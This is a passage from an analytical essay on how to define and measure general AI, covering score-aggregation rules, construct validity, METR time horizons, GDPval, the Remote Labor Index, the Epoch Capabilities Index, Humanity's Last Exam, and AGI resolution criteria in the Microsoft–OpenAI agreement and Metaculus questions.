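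That appendix covers four models from 2025 on 17 benchmarks. It contains no zeros, so the constant has no effect, but the choice of rule still changes which model ranks higher. GPT-5.1 beats Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the arithmetic mean, 58.2 to 56.5, but loses on the geometric mean, 39.7 to 42.3. A company could therefore truthfully announce either one as the more general model. The main reason for the reversal is a test of understanding what is on a computer screen, on which GPT-5.1 scored 3.5 and Claude scored 36.2.

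### Whether strengths make up for weaknesses

The ordinary average registers every improvement. GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4 in seven of the ten domains, but the minimum reflects none of these gains. An average is also less affected by chance errors in testing. Suppose a system's true level is 80 in all ten domains, but each measured score is typically off by about five points. The average will usually be within two points of 80, while the lowest score will typically be around 72, because it comes from whichever test went worst. Burnell and colleagues raise a related concern about maximums. They mention requiring a system to equal the best person in their sample, but note that it is hard to say how uncertain a maximum is.

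Another argument for averaging is that scores tend to rise and fall together. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a general factor, *g*, explained this. In people, one factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* applies the same analysis to language models and finds that one factor accounts for 90 percent of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. If models differ mainly along one dimension, combining their scores into a single number loses little information.

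The pattern may be weakening as developers train models to specialize in reasoning. On four benchmarks, the shared factor accounted for 92 percent of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64 percent among four models released from September 2024 onward. Four models are too few to establish a trend. The early figures are also high partly because newer models were better than older ones at everything.

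Even a perfect correlation between scores on different abilities would not show that a model is good at all of them. If every model scored 60 points lower on memory than on mathematics, the two scores would correlate perfectly, but every model would still have a poor memory. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero at storing memories, so there was no variation to correlate with other scores. This kind of statistical analysis can show that one number is enough to rank models, but not that a high number rules out a serious gap.

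The argument for a weakest-link rule is that abilities depend on one another. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, which one defective part can hold back however good the others are. Following a film, for example, takes hearing, sight and working memory at once. Their example of a misleading total is a system that scores 90 overall but 0 at storing memories. It would have a form of amnesia and have to relearn a project's details in every session.

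A system can sometimes use one ability to make up for weakness in another. Developers let a model reread long records of its past work because it lacks lasting memory, and connect it to a search engine because its recall is unreliable. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that rereading records becomes too inefficient and unwieldy when a task requires weeks of accumulated information. They may be right, but testers can check by giving the system a project that lasts several weeks. If it does as well as people who remember the project normally, its other abilities have made up for its lack of lasting memory on that kind of work.

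Human cases also show that a strict minimum is too demanding. A lawyer who has been deaf from birth might score close to zero in auditory processing, but nobody would conclude that she lacks general intelligence. An inability to learn anything new would be a much better reason to doubt it. The ten domains are therefore not equally essential, so a definition has to specify which of them a system may lack.

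### From a profile to a verdict

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting a system's whole profile and not just its total, which they include for convenience but admit "could be misleading". Burnell and colleagues go further and don't calculate a total. They expect a system with a significant weakness in even one faculty to be unable to do some things that most people can. But they still combine the results of several tasks into a score for each faculty, so they also have to decide whether strong results on some tasks can make up for weak results on others. Fourati also accepts that no single number can capture general intelligence, and recommends publishing the arithmetic mean alongside the stricter score.

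A profile lets readers apply their own rule, but a contract or a bet needs a yes-or-no answer. According to the AGI Society, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and said that completing at least eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Their rule is easy to apply and allows any two failures, however bad, but it gives no credit for a near miss.

A definition can also combine an average with a floor. It might require an average of at least 90 and a score of at least 50 in every domain its author considers essential. If storing memories is one of those domains, the system with amnesia fails despite its average of 90, while a system that scores 50 there and gets full marks everywhere else passes. Both thresholds are judgment calls, so the author should publish them before anyone sees the scores. Otherwise, a company can try several rules and announce the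 one its model passes.

For the models of 2026, there is little to apply such a rule to. In August 2026 the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. For GPT-6 Astra, the AGI Society cites separate results, such as 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test; 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use; and 57.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work. It notes that nobody has directly tested Astra on some of the other abilities that researchers have proposed as parts of general intelligence.

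Averaging only the available results means assuming that a system is as good at the untested abilities as it is, on average, at the tested ones. That can be a large assumption. If nobody had tested GPT-5's ability to store memories, its arithmetic mean would have been 63 instead of 57, its minimum 30 instead of 0, and its geometric mean 58 instead of 0.

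## Choosing tests and stating what they do not show

Even a complete set of scores can mislead if the tests measure something other than the abilities in the definition. Suppose a company defines a good contract translation as one that leaves every party's obligations unchanged, but scores its system by counting how many words match a lawyer's translation. A translation that drops the "not" from "shall not" reverses an obligation but still matches almost every word, so it scores much higher than a correct paraphrase.

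Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl developed the idea in 1955 for traits such as anxiety, which nobody can observe directly to check whether a test is right. They proposed checking what else should be true if the test measures the trait. Scores on an anxiety test, for example, should be higher just before an exam, and should correlate more strongly with scores on other anxiety tests than with scores on vocabulary tests. General intelligence in AI presents the same difficulty, because no instrument gives its true value.

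### From a concept to a score

In a 2001 article on measurement validity, the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier described how researchers turn a word into a number. Researchers start with everything people may mean by the word and choose one definition. They then choose tasks that should show whether the definition applies, and a way to score the results.

| Step | Contract translation | How the step can fail |
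|---|---|---|
| Concept to definition | "Translates well" becomes "leaves every party's obligations unchanged" | Clients also need a text they can read easily |
| Definition to task | The system translates 200 contracts from a public archive | The archive has no contracts with handwritten changes, or the company trained the system on it |
| Task to score | Software counts the words that match a lawyer's version | A missing "not" hardly affects the count |

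Careful work at one step can't repair a mistake at an earlier one. If the archive contains only simple leases, better scoring will only measure more exactly how well the system translates simple leases. Adcock and Collier also wanted researchers to work backward, revising a task or a definition when the scores look wrong. People who lost confidence in the Turing test after seeing GPT-4.5's results were working backward in this way.

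Psychologists check a test by comparing its scores with scores on other tests. The scores should correlate with those on tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and correlate less with those on tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both checks to 56 AI benchmarks. The second check is hard to apply to AI because models' scores on different abilities tend to rise together, so a test of reasoning and a test of spelling may rank models in the same order.

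### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how well researchers take these steps. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search for papers about benchmarks and language models left 2,189, and a language model removed the clearly unsuitable ones, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts read these and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each benchmark, the experts recorded what it was supposed to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored them and what its creators concluded.

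Of the 445 papers, 78.2 percent defined what they were measuring. The reviewers classed 47.8 percent of those definitions as contested, meaning that the thing measured, such as "harmlessness", has many possible definitions or no clear one. Overall, about 41 percent of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition, 37 percent had a contested one and 22 percent had none.

The later steps were often weak too. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3 percent took all their tasks from data that was easy to get. Only 16 percent reported how uncertain their scores were or used a statistical test to compare models. Just over half came with any evidence that they measured what they were meant to.

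The percentages are approximate, because the reviewers had to use judgment. When a second expert reviewed 46 of the papers, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without submitting them to a conference, including some of the best known.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to people who write benchmarks:

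1. Define what you are measuring, and say which aspects you leave out.
2. Measure only that. If the answers have to be in a special format, check separately whether the model can produce the format.
3. Choose tasks that represent the whole range. An exam that bans calculators uses convenient numbers, so a good result on it does not predict how a model will handle awkward ones.
4. If you reuse an older set of questions, report its weaknesses.
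5. Check whether models have already seen the questions, and keep some of them secret.
6. Report the uncertainty of the scores.
7. Study the errors, to find out whether models fail for lack of the ability or for some other reason.
8. Explain why a good score is evidence of the ability.

For contested terms, they suggest adding a negative definition, such as "repeating memorised answers is not reasoning". This applies Sartori's minimum remedy to a test. Anyone who adopts that definition has to include questions whose answers no model could have memorised.

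They apply the recommendations to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. They accept it as a test of such problems, although models do noticeably worse on newly written questions of the same kind, which suggests that many models had seen the originals. They are less willing to accept a high score as evidence of "logical reasoning", because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic.

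### The museum of everything

Some concepts may be too broad for any benchmark, however well its creators follow such advice. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, compare general benchmarks to a museum, in a *Sesame Street* book, that supposedly contains everything in the world. The monster Grover walks through rooms for tall things, for carrots and for things found on a wall, then opens a door labeled "Everything Else" and finds himself outside.

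Researchers used ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, to measure general progress in vision, and GLUE, a set of English-language tasks, to measure general progress in language understanding. Raji and colleagues object that any dataset is finite, comes from a particular context and reflects its makers' choices. They would expect the makers of a real test of general ability to choose tasks systematically or from a theory of that ability, but the collections they found looked like whatever was available. The computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff had earlier complained that machine-learning researchers competed for years to classify irises and mushrooms without any apparent effect on botany or the study of fungi.

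A small random sample can support a claim about a large group if it comes from a complete list of that group. For example, 500 computer tasks sampled this way can represent a published list of work in 50 occupations. Nobody has a complete list of everything that counts as "visual understanding", let alone general intelligence, so tests of these abilities cannot use such a sample. Hendrycks and colleagues partly address this problem by taking their ten domains from a psychological theory, but their questions still cover only some of what each domain includes.

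Raji and colleagues object to describing a benchmark as a measure of general ability, but they do not want researchers to give up benchmarks. A benchmark's creators can respond by claiming less, combining many tests, or stating in print what a high score would not establish.

### Work measured in hours

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks a model can complete, defining length as the time a skilled person needs. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks and records how long they take. It then has each model attempt the same tasks several times and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the task's length. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time.

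This measure replaces "can do the work of a software engineer" with a number that later measurements can contradict. The number has risen quickly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced it, put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at around 50 minutes. A year later, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were still improving rapidly at work relevant to AI research and development.

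Their full title adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Earlier METR publications explain part of the difficulty. In March 2026 METR's collection of about 230 tasks contained none over 30 hours, and by May METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Opus 4.6, estimated at 12 hours, was already close to that limit, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the estimate's 95 percent confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Once a model completes nearly every task in a collection, the results no longer show how much more it could do. Longer tasks would help, but METR has to pay people to spend days on them, and for many long tasks it has had to estimate the human time instead.

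The choice of curve also matters more near the limit. METR (2026) recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if the model had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. This imaginary model is better than the real one, yet its 50 percent horizon came out at 9 hours instead of 12. The real model's occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, so it fell to 50 percent later.

Other researchers have tested how far the hours can be trusted. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*,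 questions the use of human time as the unit. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that took people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that took 2 minutes. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The evidence for rapid improvement on these tasks is strong, but a difference of an hour or two between two leading models means very little.

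The horizon also applies only to certain kinds of work. METR's follow-up study, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), extended the method to other fields. METR (2026) reports that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

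The November update therefore included tasks that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of coding problems because a computer can check the answers, but it is much harder for a computer to check the choice of a research project.

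### One model at 50 and 80 percent

OpenAI's GPT-5 shows how much the required reliability changes a claim. METR measured its 50 percent horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025, and tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes the 80 percent figure as 25 minutes. Both numbers come from one curve, which METR writes in terms of logarithms but which amounts to

odds of success = (*h* ÷ *t*)^β

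Here *h* is the 50 percent horizon, *t* is the length of the task and β controls how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. A success rate of 80 percent means odds of 4 to 1, so (137 ÷ 25)^β = 4, which makes β about 0.81. The curve then gives a prediction for any length:

| Time a skilled person needs | Predicted success rate for GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
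| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

The 50 percent horizon supports this sentence:

> GPT-5 should succeed in about half of its attempts at software tasks like METR's that take a skilled person about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

The 80 percent horizon supports a different one:

> On software tasks like METR's that take a skilled person about 25 minutes, GPT-5 should succeed in about four attempts out of five.

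Which sentence is useful depends on how easily someone can detect a failure. Suppose a person checks every result and redoes the failed ones from scratch, ignoring the time it takes to give instructions. Using the model saves time only if a check takes less than the success rate multiplied by the length of the task. For a task of 2 hours and 17 minutes with a 50 percent success rate, the check must take less than 68 minutes, which is easy if a program can test the code. For a 25-minute task with an 80 percent success rate, it must take less than 20 minutes. If nobody can check the result, neither success rate may be good enough. METR notes that some work needs a success rate of at least 98 percent before it is worth automating.

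METR declines to report 99 percent horizons, although the same formula would give one of about half a minute. It estimates that it would need about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, nearly all of them free of mistakes. If faulty tasks capped every model's success rate at 98 percent, every model's 99 percent horizon would be zero.

The hours in both sentences measure how long people take, and models usually finish much sooner, so neither sentence means that GPT-5 can work unattended for that long. "Half of its attempts" is an average over very different tasks. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. "50 percent" therefore doesn't mean that a second attempt will probably work, since the task may be one that GPT-5 always fails.

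The people in the comparison were skilled but new to the project. An employee who knows the code well might finish the same task in much less than 2 hours and 17 minutes, so the horizon overstates how much of that employee's day the model could replace.

Opus 4.6 had a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours and an 80 percent horizon of a little over one hour, a wider gap than GPT-5's. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, the 50 percent horizon grew about fivefold and the 80 percent horizon about threefold. The comparison is rough, because METR added tasks and corrected its method between the two measurements, and fitting other reasonable curves would bring Opus 4.6's two figures closer together. But a company that publishes only the 50 percent horizon is choosing the more impressive of two results from the same test.

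### Work that someone would pay for

OpenAI's GDPval, named after gross domestic product, covers many more occupations. According to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), OpenAI started from the nine industries that contribute most to the US economy and picked 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on a computer. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in total. One task is to prepare a price quote for a customer of a medical equipment company. A typical task takes a professional about seven hours. Other experts compare the model's work with a professional's and choose the better one or declare a tie.

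In February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI has since replaced, had the best result. Experts preferred its work on 60 percent of the tasks and called 14 percent ties, for a total of 74 percent. Because ties count in the model's favor, a model exactly as good as the professionals would score 57 percent rather than 50, assuming 14 percent ties and an even split of the rest. GPT-5.2 Pro scored well above that, so "better than professionals more often than not" was a fair description for these tasks.

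This result does not show that the model could do 74 percent of these people's jobs. Brand and Burnham point out that each task comes with all the necessary information and a single set of instructions, whereas at work people have to find out what a client wants, search through old files and respond to comments. About 5 percent of the tasks ask for a forecast about a period that is now in the past, so a model with web access can look up what happened. Brand and Burnham expect that even a model with a perfect score would lead people to delegate and check more of their work, rather than automate their jobs from end to end.

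The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, tests AI on projects that clients commissioned. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* lists 240 of them in 23 fields, totaling more than 6,000 hours of work, for which clients paid over $140,000. Freelancers on the platform Upwork had completed the projects in an average of 29 hours each. One project is to create a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations of their features. Human judges decide whether a client would find the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's, and the share of projects that pass is the "automation rate".

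That rate was 2.5 percent for the best system when the index appeared in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, or 38 of the 240 projects, by July 2026. The newsletter Import AI (2026) gave the figure as 16.1 percent at the time. With 240 projects, chance could easily move a score of 15.8 percent by four or five points. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored 8.3 and 6.3 percent, a difference of five projects, which is too small to show that either is better at this work.

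Some of the increase since 2025 comes from changes in the test conditions. In the first tests, systems had one hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. The newer models had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent that criticized the work until it judged the work acceptable. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others, because it costs more to run. These conditions are a reasonable way to find out what each system can do, but the rise from 2.5 to 15.8 percent reflects changes in both the models and their harnesses.

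The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace its human judges with an AI judge. The researchers adjusted it to match human verdicts on earlier models, then applied it to GPT-5.5. It passed 17.9 percent of the projects, while human judges passed 6.3 percent. For one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model that was supposed to produce the picture was malformed. A judge has to inspect the 3D file to notice this. The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it was useful for comparisons, but its grading errors nearly tripled GPT-5.5's score.

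GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are both meant to measure economically valuable work, yet GPT-5.2 scored 71 percent on GDPval and 2.5 percent on the Remote Labor Index. Much of the difference comes from the tasks. GDPval tasks mostly involve research and documents, while Remote Labor Index projects mostly involve images, video, sound and 3D designs, and they take longer. Neither benchmark alone can show whether a system outperforms people at "most economically valuable work", as OpenAI's charter puts it. That depends on how much of the economy's work resembles each benchmark, and neither includes enough of that work to settle the question.

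Project length alone does not explain the low scores on the Remote Labor Index. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long people had needed, the models did no worse on the long ones. No model could do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but models could finish in minutes some digital art that takes a person hours. The Center therefore did not calculate a time horizon. METR's curve is based on the assumption that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI, which is roughly true of software tasks but not of freelance work in general.

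### One scale for many tests

A researcher can combine existing tests instead of narrowing the claim. The research institute Epoch AI does this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which draws on 41 benchmarks. An ordinary average would not work because few models have scores on every benchmark, and a 50% score on a hard benchmark indicates more capability than the same score on an easy one.

Epoch AI solves this with item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. If two models took the same test, their scores show which is stronger. If one of them also took a harder test, its result there indicates how the other would have done. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the statistical model, in which

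expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the capability of the AI model, *D* is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α determines how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the known results. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 160 and an α of 0.1, a model with a capability of 160 should score 50 percent on it, one at 150 should score 27 percent, and one at 174 should score 80 percent.

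The formula uses only the difference between *C* and *D*. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions the same, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In November 2026 its newsletter reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it soon afterward. Differences between scores can be compared, so Fable 5.2 is further above GPT-5 (24 points) than GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet (20 points). But with an arbitrary zero point, ratios of scores are meaningless. Fable 5.2 is not 16 percent more capable than GPT-5, just as 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10.

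The index is good for tracking progress over several years because it continues after models have mastered the older tests. No point on its scale corresponds to a person, however, so it does not show where AGI begins. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab found the underlying scores hard to interpret for this reason and extended the method to include human results. The extended method has trouble with benchmarks that are easy for people and hard for models, because a single scale gives each benchmark only one difficulty.

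A pooled score also measures only what its tests cover, even if it combines 41 benchmarks. When Epoch AI looked for a recent acceleration in AI progress, the three measures that showed one were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers. Epoch AI warned that other abilities may not have sped up as much.

Epoch AI has compared scores on the index with how well models do its own employees' work. In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that the staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research, and graded the results like a colleague's work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65 percent. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, and none met the institute's standard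 for an employee. One small institute can't represent all office work, but its results show that a model can have the highest capability score on record and still be unable to take over an ordinary research job.

### Printing what a score would not show

Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in 2025, has about 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, many at doctoral level. Each has a short answer that a computer can check. The organizers kept only questions that the leading models of the time got wrong, which partly explains why initial scores were below 10 percent. Scores rose quickly, and Google reported 37.5 percent for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Later models have done better.

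The paper that introduced the exam states that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed questions with verifiable answers, but would not by itself suggest that a system can do research independently or that it is AGI. The researchers wrote this before any model did well, so nobody can accuse them of changing the standard in response to a high score.

Saying what a test does not show is negative identification applied to a test instead of a term, and it is just as useless when vague. "Results may not generalize," for example, is true of every test. The statement about Humanity's Last Exam names two conclusions that people were likely to draw, and a reader can see what further evidence each would need. To show that a system can do research, someone would have to give it an open problem and judge what it discovers. METR's page likewise gives three specific reasons why an eight-hour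 horizon does not mean that AI can automate all jobs: its human workers lacked context, its tasks are mostly about software, and most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score.

### When readers ignore the disclaimer

Critics may reply that hardly anyone reads such statements. For example, METR published cautions about its graph, but people shared the graph without them. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how researchers, engineers and businesspeople repeatedly post it on social media, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. MIT Technology Review, as Newsroom America summarizes it, also found that people often misinterpreted the graph.

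People also extend the results to work that METR did not test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, November 2026) compared internal figures from OpenAI and Google with time horizons that others had extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap shows how far wrong a reader can go by treating a horizon for self-contained tasks as a forecast for research in general. It does not show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, since the companies' figures are about messier work and the horizons compared with them are extrapolations.

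The critics are right that a caution on a separate page does little for someone who sees only a screenshot. But benchmark writers can put the limits where people can't easily remove them:

- **In the name.** "Long tasks" is broader than METR's mostly software tasks, and "Humanity's Last Exam" suggests a finality that its own paper disclaims. Brand and Burnham remark that GDPval and the Remote Labor Index don't live up to their names either. "Freelance Media Projects Index" would be duller and harder to misread.
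- **In the unit.** "Fable 5 matched the freelancer on 38 of 240 projects" invites fewer mistakes than "an automation rate of 15.8 percent", which sounds like a share of all labor.
- **In the graph.** If METR always drew the 50 and 80 percent horizons together, a screenshot would include both.
- **By leaving a number out.** METR does not publish 99 percent horizons, and the Center for AI Safety does not publish time horizons for freelance work. Nobody can quote a figure that doesn't exist.

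A disclaimer can be useful in a dispute even if most readers miss it. If a company announces that its model is AGI because of a high score on Humanity's Last Exam, a journalist can challenge the claim by quoting the disclaimer in the exam's paper. Without the disclaimer, the journalist would have to argue about what the exam's creators meant, and the company could say that critics had invented the limit after seeing the result.

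The contract translation company could print under its score, "This result does not show that the system can translate contracts with handwritten changes, or that clients can use its translations before a lawyer checks them." A client with many handwritten changes in its contracts would then know to run another test before signing up.

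## Writing a criterion that other people must apply

Suppose the client does sign up, and agrees to pay the translation company a bonus once its system is "as good as a lawyer". Unlike in an advertisement, money now depends on how that phrase is interpreted, so each side has a reason to read it in its own favor. The people who apply it may not know the people who wrote it, and may be applying it years later, when the system and the tests have changed. A researcher can report that a result is undecided, but the client still has to know whether to pay.

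A resolution criterion, the written rule that settles a forecast, bet or contract clause, must therefore name the evidence, the judge, the date and what happens in unclear cases. For the bonus, the test might use 200 contracts from the client's own files and take place every June until 2030. Two lawyers whom neither side employs would judge the results, and a third would decide if they disagreed.

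A forecast in *AI and Its Consequences* comes close to this standard. It puts a 90 percent probability on AI agents being able, by the end of March 2027, to do software engineering tasks that take people eight hours or more, with a success rate of at least 50 percent. It names METR's evaluations "and/or other publicly available evaluations" as the evidence. Even so, two careful readers would have disagreed about whether Claude Opus 4.6 qualified, because METR's best estimate was above eight hours but the confidence interval began well below. The forecast also doesn't say which evaluation counts if METR's result conflicts with another group's. Later progress has probably made both ambiguities harmless here, but they would matter if money depended on a close result.

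### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years, Microsoft's and OpenAI's rights depended on the word "AGI". Microsoft had been OpenAI's partner since 2019 and had a license to its technology, but OpenAI said publicly that the license excluded AGI and that its own board would decide when the company had achieved it. Industry watchers warned that this left Microsoft dependent on OpenAI's definitions and decisions, according to Computing's *Microsoft takes 27% stake as OpenAI becomes public benefit corporation*.

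A more exact standard became public in late 2024. Simon Willison, a programmer who has traced the clause's history on his blog, quotes a news report about documents that OpenAI had distributed to investors. According to that report, AGI meant systems that could generate the maximum profits to which early investors, including Microsoft, were entitled, about $100 billion.

An accountant can check a profit, but profit depends on much more than a system's abilities. A company with no competitors might earn $20 billion a year from its system and reach the threshold in five years. It might never reach it if three rivals sold equally good systems at cost. A system that only placed advertisements could reach the threshold without being general. The word "capable" also makes the criterion much harder to check, because accounts show what a company has earned, not what its systems could earn.

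*The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2025), the companies' statement of October 28, 2025, contains no profit threshold. Under the new terms, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would then verify the declaration. This took the final decision away from OpenAI, which stood to gain from early verification because it was paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI.

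The statement does not define AGI, name the panel's members or set a voting rule or a deadline. The contract may have done so, but outsiders had no way to predict a verdict. The panel could also only verify a declaration by OpenAI, so it had nothing to decide unless OpenAI made one. Microsoft's exclusive rights lasted "until Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)", while the revenue share lasted until the panel verified it. If a panel had taken a year to reach a verdict, the companies could have disagreed about who held which rights in the meantime.

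Elsewhere in the same agreement, the companies relied less on the term "AGI". Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first, so a deadlocked panel could not have extended them past 2030. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI itself before any declaration, a limit on computing power would apply to its models. Anyone with access to the records can measure computing power, but whether a company is trying to build AGI is a matter of opinion.

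According to Willison, the companies said in February 2026 that the definition and the process were unchanged. In April they abandoned both, and The Decoder reported that fixed dates had replaced the AGI clause.

| Right or payment | Terms of October 2025 | Terms of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's exclusive cloud rights | Until AGI | Ended |
| Microsoft's license to models and products | Through 2032, including models after AGI | Through 2032, no longer exclusive |
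| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030 |

When Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era five months later, his words therefore no longer affected Microsoft's license. Companies don't need a panel to determine whether 2032 has arrived, and that certainty is very useful when they plan large investments. But a date can't keep AGI outside a commercial license, which was the purpose of OpenAI's original exception. If OpenAI builds AGI in 2028, Microsoft will have a license to it.

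### Metaculus's two questions

Metaculus is a website where people publish probabilities for future events and are scored for accuracy. Its AGI forecasts come from two questions, each with four tests. The easier question is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020), and *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* summarizes its criteria. The harder question asks about the first "general" AI system.

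| | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound, against judges who try to expose it |
| Language or knowledge | Score 90 percent on Winograd schemas | Average 90 percent on an exam in many subjects, with at least 75 percent in each |
| Mathematics or programming | Reach the 75th percentile on the SAT's mathematics section, from images of the pages | Solve 90 percent of a set of job-interview programming problems at the first attempt |
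| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions |

A Winograd schema tests common sense by asking what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", for example, the system has to identify what is too big. The SAT is an American college entrance exam.

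Both questions require one system to pass all four tests. This rules out a collection of specialized programs, as well as a system that excels at mathematics but can't play the game. The subject exam sets both a required average and a minimum score.

Some of these tests have become obsolete since 2020, and the wording deals with this in three ways. The Loebner Prize, a yearly chatbot contest, was last held in 2019, and nobody ever won silver. The question requires only a test "of the type" that would win silver, so it can still be applied without the contest, but somebody had to decide what that type was. Metaculus's administrators looked at old transcripts, saw that judges had asked Winograd questions, and concluded that the test needed reasonably well-informed judges who try to expose the machine. In the 2025 study in which GPT-4.5 passed a Turing test, the judges were ordinary participants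 with five minutes for each conversation. Under a looser reading, that study might have satisfied the criterion.

The question specifies SAT exams from about 2015 to 2020. Testers can still use them despite the SAT's later redesign, but the exams and their answers have been available for years, so a model may have memorized them. For the Winograd schemas, the question allows any robust version on which people also score at least 90 percent, so testers can replace a leaked set, although two sets can differ in difficulty.

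*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four tests for weakly general AI because it is the only adversarial one. Judges can learn what gives a machine away and ask about it next time, while the other three tests stay the same however good the systems become. A forecaster therefore has to predict the judges' skill as well as the machine's.

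The question about general AI can resolve in three ways. Someone can demonstrate a system that passes every test, the developers can make a "confident credible statement" that it would, or a committee can decide by majority vote. The question's author sits on the committee and chooses the other two members, who must be AI experts. Accepting a statement is practical because no company has much reason to build a model car just to settle a forecast. But it also lets an interested party supply the evidence, and the word "credible" is the only safeguard. The date is better defined. It is the day the developers first publicly described the system and its capabilities, so a slow committee doesn't change the answer.

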